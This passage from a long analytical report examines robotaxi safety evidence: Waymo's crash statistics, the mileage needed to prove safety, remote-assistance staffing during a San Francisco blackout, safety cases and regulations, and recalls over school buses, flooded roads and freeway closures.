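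Even so, the few stops that lasted did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a street that a fire crew needed. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. The surge of requests from cars had also slowed the hotline, so cars waiting for help made it harder for people to get them moved. One call took 53 minutes.

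Waymo says that its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two. The city documented at least four cars moved by emergency workers and considers that an undercount, because its employees had more urgent work than filling in reports.

This event weakens the companies' claim that their cars are safe without an answer. There is no sign that the waiting cars hit anyone, but a stopped car that is safe for its passengers may still endanger a patient in an ambulance behind it. The cars were designed to pull over automatically if they lost their connection. Here the connection apparently worked but the answer was late, so they stayed where they were. A time limit on waiting might have helped, after which a car would treat the junction as a four-way stop or look for a place to park. Waymo has not listed such a limit among its changes.

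Waymo has made several other changes. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in questions about dead signals triggers an alert. Waymo has also given hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing urgent problems. These changes address the cause directly, although marking blacked-out regions removes some of the human checks that Waymo once thought necessary.

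Waymo described the event as a novel challenge, but Smart Cities Dive reported that Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". The city's records partly support him. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message.

### A staffing calculation

Requests usually arrive at different times from different cars, which lets a small staff serve a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. The average number of assistants busy at any moment is

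A = N × r × m / 60

where N is the number of cars on the road, r the requests per car per hour that need an answer, and m the minutes an assistant spends on each. Waymo keeps the real values of r and m confidential, so the table uses invented ones. It also assumes that 2,000 cars are on the road and that 800 of them are in the blackout.

| | Cars | Requests per car per hour | Minutes per request | Assistants busy |
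|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening, whole fleet | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Blackout, affected cars | 800 | 6 | 1 | 80 |
| Blackout, other cars | 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

On the ordinary evening, half of the 70 assistants are free. In the blackout, the fleet needs 100 assistants. Requests arrive at 100 a minute, but the assistants can answer only 70, so a queue forms. It stops growing because waiting cars make no new requests. If each affected car drives for 10 minutes between requests, the wait levels off at about five and a half minutes per request. Roughly 280 of the 800 affected cars are then stopped at any moment (calculated).

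The actual request rate was probably lower than six an hour, since each car crossed only eight or nine dark signals on average (calculated). But probably fewer than 70 assistants had the right certificate.

Hiring would be expensive, because the extra 30 or more people would have little to do on most evenings. Halving the requests from affected cars reduces the total to 60 assistants, and halving the time per request reduces it to 50. Waymo's blackout marker is therefore a sensible remedy, as long as the next emergency also involves dark traffic lights. After an earthquake, the cars might request help with rubble, cracked roads and people in the street all at once. The mobile network might also fail, and every car would then try to pull over at the same time, possibly on an evacuation route.

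### What the companies disclosed

Markey's office asked seven companies about their assistants in February 2026. The replies give locations and some connection delays.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | United States | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
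| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine rather than US driving licences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this a serious risk and cites research in which a 300 ms delay made remote driving dangerous. That finding matters for Tesla's direct control, but much less for a stationary car waiting for advice. Waymo says it answers requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, so an extra tenth of a second adds little. In San Francisco, the cars waited for minutes because too few people were free to answer. The licences deserve more attention than the delay because road rules differ between countries, although Waymo says it trains the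 overseas staff in local rules and gives the most complex tasks to employees in the United States.

At the hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many extra staff it had hired for surges. A California law requires companies, from 1 July 2026, to staff a telephone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, wants remote assistance itself to be regulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A regulator would need to know how often the cars request remote assistance, but all seven companies refused to give Markey's office that figure.

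## What would show readiness for situations not yet met

Nobody can test a car on a situation that nobody has thought of, so any evidence that a car is ready for one has to be indirect. Some people in the field think a long driving record is enough. A fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles has already met many unusual situations, and its crash rate reflects the ones it handled badly. Others think a driving record is weak evidence about severe events that have not happened yet. They want the company to write out its reasons for believing the car is safe, with evidence for each, and to let outsiders look for flaws.

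For years this was mostly an argument about calculations, because no driverless fleet had driven far enough for its record to be worth debating, but Waymo's fleet now has.

### How far a fleet has to drive without a death

The arithmetic comes from two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. Suppose a car has a probability F of a failure in any one mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, the fleet needs a clean run so long that a car with rate F would manage it only 5% of the time:

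(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F)

The top of the fraction is −2.996. When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3/F. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, after n miles without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, autonomous cars would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

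If anyone dies during the run, the run must be longer. The first row below is Kalra and Paddock's figure. The other rows extend it and are calculated with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

| Deaths during the run | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Showing a modest improvement is harder still. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference, and about 11 billion (calculated) for an 80% chance. A lower injury rate is much easier to show because injuries are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, about 4 million injury-free miles are enough to show that a fleet's rate is lower.

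Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving before putting them on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pointed out that, as a result, nobody may be able to measure the safety of these cars until a great many of them are already on the road. But if the cars are in fact safer than human drivers, delaying their sale to collect proof leads to avoidable deaths every year.

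### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. Both include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts and intervals in this table are calculated from the published rates, and the intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human estimate.

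| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The reduction in crashes varies by type. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and in 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. In many of those, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that other drivers had caused most of them. Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment instead of 13, a difference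 too small to rule out chance.

Waymo collects the data, chooses the method and writes the analysis, which is a good reason for suspicion. But the crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the list. Waymo's researchers also published the method and results for the first 56.7 million miles in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, after peer review. The reviewers did not check the later updates, which Waymo says use the same method.

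The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. For its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read the crash reports themselves and kept only crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, which is 68% fewer than human drivers would have had (59 to 75% fewer, calculated as above). Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

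Critics mostly object to the comparison with human drivers, because the benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and reckless ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman criticizes companies that compare low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk conditions. Waymo adjusts for location by giving more weight to the human crash rate in areas where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82% (calculated). The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims using a stricter benchmark, cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 90% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25 million miles.

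The evidence on injuries is strong. Up to mid-2026, a Waymo car on these streets was much less likely than a human-driven one to be in a crash that hurt somebody, and no plausible objection to the benchmark would reverse that finding.

The count omits some harm. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police statistics don't include untouched vehicles either. Understanding AI describes a Waymo car that was stopped on a freeway when an SUV tried to drive round it and hit a pickup, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. The table would also exclude that crash because the comparison doesn't cover freeways. Nor does it include the robotaxi that passed a loading school bus in Austin or the one that held up an ambulance in San Francisco. Koopman's view of such cases is that companies can't keep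 relying on luck as they put more cars on the road.

### What the record supports about deaths

Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even a spotless record over that distance falls just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo does not publish deaths separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Any fatal crash that it has classified is among the three in the first row of the table, so there have been between none and three. With none, Waymo could almost claim a death rate below the human one. With three, it would be nowhere near. (The comparison is rough in any case, because the 2013 rate covers every kind of road and counts people instead of vehicles.)

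This uncertainty may not last long. Waymo (2026) put the total at a little over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, it would pass 435 million in the spring of 2027. If deaths stay very rare, a task that looked in 2016 as if it would take decades could be finished within a year or two.

Waymo offers indirect evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is encouraging as far as human mistakes go, but crashes between human drivers cannot include the kinds that only software would cause, such as pulling over with a pedestrian under the car.

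The record also cannot rule out rare disasters. A fault that killed ten people once every billion miles, on average, would add one death per 100 million miles, which is nearly the death rate for all human driving. Yet a fleet would have a 76% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without encountering it (calculated).

### Estimating how much is still unseen

A crash rate combines situations that a fleet has met many times with ones it has met once. There is a simple way to separate them and to estimate how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked it out while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If a fleet has recorded N unusual events, and N₁ is the number of kinds that it has seen exactly once, then

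probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

To see why, suppose one of the N events is removed at random. The chance that its kind is absent from the rest is N₁/N, because N₁ of the events are the only examples of their kinds. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in N events with probability N·p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, and summing this over all kinds gives the expected N₁. Dividing by N leaves the sum of p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the chance that an event is of a kind absent from the N − 1 before it.

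In the earlier long-tail example, with its 100,000 equally rare kinds of event, a fleet recorded about 10,000 events in 10 million km. Roughly 9,050 kinds would have appeared once and 470 more than once. The estimated chance that the next event would be of a kind new to the fleet is therefore 9,050/10,000, or about 90%. After 437 million km, the length of Waymo's record, that chance would fall to 1.3%, but a fleet driving as far each day as Waymo's does now would still meet about eleven new kinds a day (all calculated).

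The estimate is useful because it doesn't require a list of the kinds of situations not yet met. A company could calculate it from its own logs, and a share that stayed high would be a warning no matter how low the crash rate was. Waymo's published safety data do not include it.

The formula has serious limits, though. Its answer depends on how finely the engineers sort events. The crooked pickup in Phoenix was nothing new if all towed vehicles count as one kind of event, but nearly everything is new if each towing angle counts as a separate kind. The software or a reviewer also has to notice that an event was unusual before anyone can count it. The formula gives only the chance of meeting something new, so it doesn't show whether the car will cope. It also assumes that the next mile will resemble the earlier ones.

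### Two fleets with the same crash rate

Koopman's argument about heavy tails concerns what happens after engineers fix the problems they have found. Consider two hypothetical fleets that each crash once per million miles. Ten kinds of situation cause all the crashes in fleet A, while 100,000 kinds, each 10,000 times rarer than those in fleet A, cause all the crashes in fleet B. In this example, every encounter with one of these situations ends in a crash. The engineers change nothing for the first 100 million miles, then completely fix the failures in every kind of situation they have seen.

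| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of situation that cause a crash | 10 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between meetings with one kind | 10 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Crashes in the first 100 million miles | about 100 | about 100 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | nearly 100 |
| Crashes in the next 100 million miles, after the repairs | about 0 | about 99.9 |

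Before the repairs, the two fleets have the same crash rate, but the Good-Turing estimate is about zero for fleet A and nearly one for fleet B. The repairs leave fleet A almost free of crashes and improve fleet B by 0.1%.

Koopman thinks real roads are much closer to fleet B, and that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning this. He thinks the useful question is whether they can catch enough edge cases for the public to accept the risk from the rest, and he expects the answer to take a decade, if one comes at all.

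Waymo's figures allow a weak test. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists and 96% at intersections. At almost five times that distance, the figures are 93%, 86%, 82% and 96%. The long tail has not worsened the results as the fleet spread, which is evidence against the more pessimistic predictions. Years of repairs have not improved the results much either. This is roughly what one would expect of fleet B, but it could also mean that most of the remaining crashes are other people's fault and no repair could prevent them.

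Those who trust the record can reasonably reply to the table that people riding in fleet B are exactly as safe as people riding in fleet A during the first 100 million miles, and that if human drivers crash four times as often, both fleets prevent a lot of injuries. A car does not have to handle every strange situation well to be worth having. The record is the first thing to check when estimating how many people a fleet will hurt next year, on the same streets and with much the same software. But an average is of little use for predicting how the car will behave in a situation it hasn't met, because such situations contribute so little to it.

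### New cities, freeways and software

We can't safely assume that the streets and software will stay the same. Waymo keeps adding cities, and each one starts with a short record. In Atlanta, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a serious-injury crash, which the company's table shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had about a 15% chance of having none (calculated). Atlanta's record alone therefore doesn't prove that the cars are safer. Better evidence is that injury crashes were 65% to 90% lower than for human drivers in each of the five cities, which makes a similar result in a similar sixth city quite likely. None of the five gets much snow, so this evidence doesn't cover snowy cities.

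The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has few freeway miles, so it is almost no help with the roads covered by California's freeway ban of November 2026. A low injury rate at city intersections is weak evidence about merging at 65 mph, or about the danger of stopping where nobody expects a stationary car.

Software changes also mean that old miles may say less about how the current release will behave. Waymo pools the results of every release, arguing that researchers do the same for other safety technology and that smaller samples have less statistical power. Both points are true, but pooling can hide a recent fault, and the one behind Cruise's bus collision had been on the road for only ten weeks. At Waymo's recent pace, a release would cover about 38 million miles in that time. If nobody were seriously injured, the rule of three would put the rate of serious crashes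 below 0.08 per million miles, compared with the human rate of 0.21. For deaths, ten weeks without one would only show a rate below about 8 per 100 million miles, which is seven times the human rate (calculated). All of this evidence would arrive after the release was already on the road.

The formulas treat every mile as a separate trial, which doesn't suit emergencies that affect a whole city. When the power failed in San Francisco, for example, hundreds of cars faced the same difficulty at the same moment. The sample size for blackouts is therefore the number of blackouts, and for major earthquakes it is zero, however far the fleet has driven.

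Waymo says that the data from its record are a check after the event, and does not claim that they settle the question. It says it uses other methods, set out in a safety case, to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

### What a safety case contains

Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power have for decades written safety cases to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that a shuttle poses no unreasonable risk on a particular route. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until each can be supported directly with a test result, an analysis or a record. They set acceptance criteria in advance to define what results would be good enough. They also have to estimate and justify the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all this.

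Hodge, Paterson and Habli also stress that every learned component needs its own safety requirements, derived from how it could contribute to harm, and that the case has to stay true while the vehicle is in use. Because streets and traffic change, the operator must keep checking the case's assumptions and record any violation that would undermine it.

Two documents describe how to do this for automated vehicles. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers the whole safety case. It lists a very large number of topics that a case has to address or justify leaving out, but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test. It also calls for an independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are field measurements that are each tied to a claim and have a limit beyond which that claim is in doubt. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the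 parts of a road vehicle that use artificial intelligence. Among other things, it deals with how developers justify their choice of training data and argue that a learned component is safe enough. It builds on ISO 21448's analysis of functions that are unsafe even when nothing is broken.

### A branch for the reversing truck

Here is a possible branch for the Las Vegas shuttle, with invented numbers. Its top claim is that large vehicles reversing across the shuttle's path do not put people at unreasonable risk.

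| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance criterion | Field indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects an articulated truck early | Track tests by day, at night and in rain | Detection beyond 25 m in 99.9% of approaches | Late detections per 1,000 trucks |
| It predicts where both halves of the truck will go | Forecasts compared with recorded manoeuvres | Error under 0.5 m, three seconds ahead, in 99% of cases | Share of larger errors |
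| It stops clear of that area, or backs away if the truck keeps coming | Simulations that continue after the shuttle stops, and staged runs | At most 1 contact in 100,000 encounters | Trucks that come within 1 m of a stopped shuttle |
| The attendant can take over | Timed drills | Controller in use within 5 seconds in 95% of drills | Trips with the controller out of reach |

By the same rule of three, engineers need 300,000 runs without a contact to support a limit of one contact in 100,000 encounters, and the trucks and drivers must vary as they do in real life. At a minute each, the runs would take 5,000 hours. Many computers can share that work in simulation, but it is too much to stage on a track. The third claim therefore depends on the simulated trucks moving like real ones. That needs its own evidence, perhaps from staging a few dozen manoeuvres with real trucks and repeating them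 in the simulator.

If 100 shuttles each met 20 reversing trucks a week, they would have 104,000 encounters a year and, at the permitted limit, about one contact. The operator would have to state this residual risk and explain why a low-speed bump once a year is acceptable, for instance because the shuttle will have stopped and nobody can be standing between the vehicles.

The last column is the most useful part for situations the authors got wrong. If a truck stops half a metre from a shuttle, nobody is hurt and the event appears in no crash statistics. If the operator expected two such events in the first month and recorded twelve, it would have good reason to doubt the third claim before any collision.

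If Navya and Keolis had written this branch in 2017, they would probably have found that they had no test result to support the assumption that a truck driver will notice a stationary shuttle and stop. But a safety case has the same weakness as a list of scenarios, because this branch exists only if the developers have thought of reversing trucks.

For situations that nobody has thought of, a safety case can at most offer a rough estimate, made by multiplying how often the fleet meets something new, how often the car handles a new thing dangerously, and how bad the consequences are. In the Good-Turing example, a new kind of event turned up about every 79,000 km. If one in 1,000 of them led to an injury crash, the rate would be 0.02 such crashes per million miles, compared with the human rate of 3.77 (calculated). The logs might show how often new events occur, but the one in 1,000 is a guess,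 and the estimate depends heavily on it. A company could support that figure by testing its cars on surprises that outsiders had invented and kept secret, which would be more convincing than more analysis.

### Arguments written to persuade

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to launch the vehicle, and they start from the conclusion that it is safe. It is easy to collect evidence for a claim one already believes, and a long document with numbered claims can make a weak argument look rigorous. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review three years later found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed throughout that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe.

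Defenders of safety cases reply that this is a reason to write them better. An independent assessor can be told to look for flaws in the case, not just check that it is complete. The case can list, next to each claim, the findings that would refute it. Field indicators help most, because a company that has committed to a number cannot dispute it later.

The reply is sound only if the company sets the limits before it has the results and shows them to someone with the power to stop a launch. Waymo says that its safety case contains its acceptance criteria and test results, but the public account gives neither, so an outsider cannot tell whether the criteria are strict. Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, has an interest in the method's reputation, though he has sharply criticized the companies that use it. The Nimrod case is also a warning to the other side, because confidence in a good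 record misled the people who wrote it.

### What regulators require in late 2026

Regulators have largely chosen to rely on a structured argument for safety, with the driving record as a later check. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reports that the manufacturer must have a safety management system that passes an audit and covers the product's whole life, and must show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible. It must also present a safety case, record safety-relevant data in the vehicle, and keep reporting on performance after sale. According to *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (WAM, 2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

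The regulation sets no numerical threshold for this standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, contrasts the safety case with a single pass mark for performance. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to session reports on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs. This approach is sensible for unforeseen situations because a company can train its vehicles for a fixed test, but it depends heavily on the competence of whoever reviews the safety case.

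The forum adopted the same text under two treaties with different effects. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition of approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. WAM reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but an official of the UN working party told AFP he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the 1958 version, since new regulations under that agreement normally take at least six months to take effect.

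The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They require tests, reports from the field and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. As adopted, they limited approval to small series of up to 1,500 cars of a type per year. They also give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptance criterion. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph (calculated), so in practice a manufacturer has to argue from other evidence that its vehicles meet it.

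The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard as that of a careful and competent human driver. The government planned to permit pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the full approval scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the existing safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well a computer drives. States decide whether a driverless car may operate, and California does so through permits. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. The United States voted for the UN rules, but under the 1998 agreement its vote only commits it to consider them in its own rule-making. It relies more than the others on the driving record, but it requires companies to report only their crashes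 to NHTSA, not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Among the robotaxi companies that IIHS examined, only Waymo had published its mileage.

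## Whether a repair holds after an unforeseen failure

A robotaxi company can correct its software once and send the correction to every car it owns, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Any one unforeseen failure should therefore happen only a few times. Developers see this as a large part of how to handle the long tail of rare situations. When Waymo announced a recall over school buses in December 2025, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, promised to keep "making necessary fixes as part of our commitment to continuous improvement", according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

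The argument works only if a repair covers more than the event that prompted it. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes. The company described each fault in a recall filing, and similar incidents followed its first attempt at each repair.

Some of these were recognition faults, in which the software did not detect or understand something, such as a sign closing a ramp. Others were priority faults, in which it detected the hazard but gave more weight to another goal. Engineers can test a repair to recognition by showing the software many closed ramps and counting how many it misses. Priorities are harder to repair because the competing goal usually has a good reason behind it, and a car that gives it too little weight will fail in the opposite way.

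### School buses

Recall 25E084 covered a fault in which some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on because their software treated them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The cars already had features for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The fault appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.

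Waymo responded quickly. The first event it knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed its extended stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a correction before the next regular release. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November, and it stopped them from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions. By the time it filed the recall on 10 December, all 3,067 vehicles had the new software.

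NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo car in Georgia stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it, close to pupils getting off, and along its other side. In Austin, the school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars by late November. In an email to Waymo titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA asked whether the company had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, and whether it had a suitable fix (Topka, 2025).

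Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district replied that five more incidents had occurred in November. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved cars without it. But the incidents in January 2026 happened after every car had the update. The NTSB is investigating one on 12 January, in which a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals, and one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

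The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars, apparently without success. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED article with a headline to that effect as evidence that training does not always fix an edge case. He does not describe the data or how Waymo used them, so the episode is hard to interpret. Recordings of buses could help a car recognise a stop arm without necessarily changing how it responds.

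On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which summarises the opening document, NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", though the total is confidential. "A majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the remedy.

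"A majority" of incidents after the remedy could describe either a good repair or a useless one. If NHTSA's count runs up to the day it opened the query, it covers about 8 school weeks with the faulty software and about 36 with the corrected software. Suppose also that the fleet drove 2 million miles a week in the first period, as NHTSA reported at the time, and an average of 3.5 million in the second. On these assumptions, the incident rate per mile fell by about 80% if 60% of the incidents came after the remedy, but did not fall at all if 90% did (both calculated). If the count ended earlier, the repair would look worse. Publicity may also have led districts to report more of what their bus cameras recorded.

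Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026", The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. If that is complete, the company went from 12 citations in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025 to none in roughly 20 school weeks since the end of March, with far more cars on the road. That would be good evidence, suggesting that the November update was only a partial repair and that later changes worked much better. But the claim is Waymo's own, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. It would help more to know how many stopped school buses the cars meet. By the rule of three, if a car used to pass one bus in every 1,000 illegally, then 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

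### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA on 6 May, says the defect could cause cars on faster roads to slow but not stop for a lane they had detected as possibly impassable. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

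The software recognized the water well enough to justify stopping. The filing does not explain why it kept the car moving. Slowing down may have scored well as a compromise, because stopping in a lane on a fast road is also dangerous. But a slower car can still lose its grip in deep water, and it still obstructs the traffic behind it.

The same day, Waymo restricted its cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This was a sensible stopgap, but the filing mentions no change to what the software does when it detects deep water, so a car that reached a flood despite the restrictions could well have made the same choice again. The restrictions also require somebody to predict where water will collect.

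The restrictions were not enough to keep Waymo's cars out of flooded streets. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering them, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The article does not give the speed limits, so these may have been slower streets that the restrictions did not cover, or faster ones that the restrictions missed.

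Waymo promised a final remedy in its filing. On 11 May, NHTSA replied that the company had not supplied one and required an amended report. November articles from CBS News and Engadget mention the floods but not a final remedy. They are mainly about freeways, so the omission is weak evidence that no final remedy exists.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Within a year, 24 of them had driven into closed lanes or construction zones in incidents that the company reported to NHTSA. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the first freeway recall, with AutoSpies' account of the second, 26E086.

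| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Did not recognise ramp closure signs (Phoenix) |
| 19 April | 5 | Did not recognise ramp closure signs (Phoenix) |
| 18 May | 7 | Put other freeway hazards first, did not recognise the construction zone, or both (San Francisco Bay Area) |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Not given in published accounts |
| 9 November | 3 | Not given in published accounts |

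In Phoenix, the cars entered closures because they failed to recognize them. Road crews had planned the closures, so Waymo could partly compensate by telling the cars where the closures were. Waymo restricted freeway driving, introduced measures that included better awareness of closures, and then let the cars return to freeways.

In the Bay Area a month later, seven cars in one day drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said this happened partly because its software had put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of construction zones. A gap between cones may look like a good escape from a truck that is drifting over, but there may be people on foot behind the cones who do not expect traffic. Elliot Slade, a passenger caught in a construction zone that May, told CBS News that his car sped up despite signs and lights, and that he thought he and his fiancée were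 going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway.

Waymo again took its cars off freeways on 19 May, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes. When it first filed the recall on 17 June, it told NHTSA that it would update the filing once it had deployed a remedy. In the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo described a remedy that addressed both kinds of fault. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more scope to help. The update reached the cars between 16 and 29 June, and Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. It did not state in the filing whether only updated cars returned to freeways in those first days.

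The entries resumed in October. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited three cars that drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates these entries to 5 November, while AutoSpies reports three entries on 9 November. Either there were two groups of three or one of the dates is wrong.

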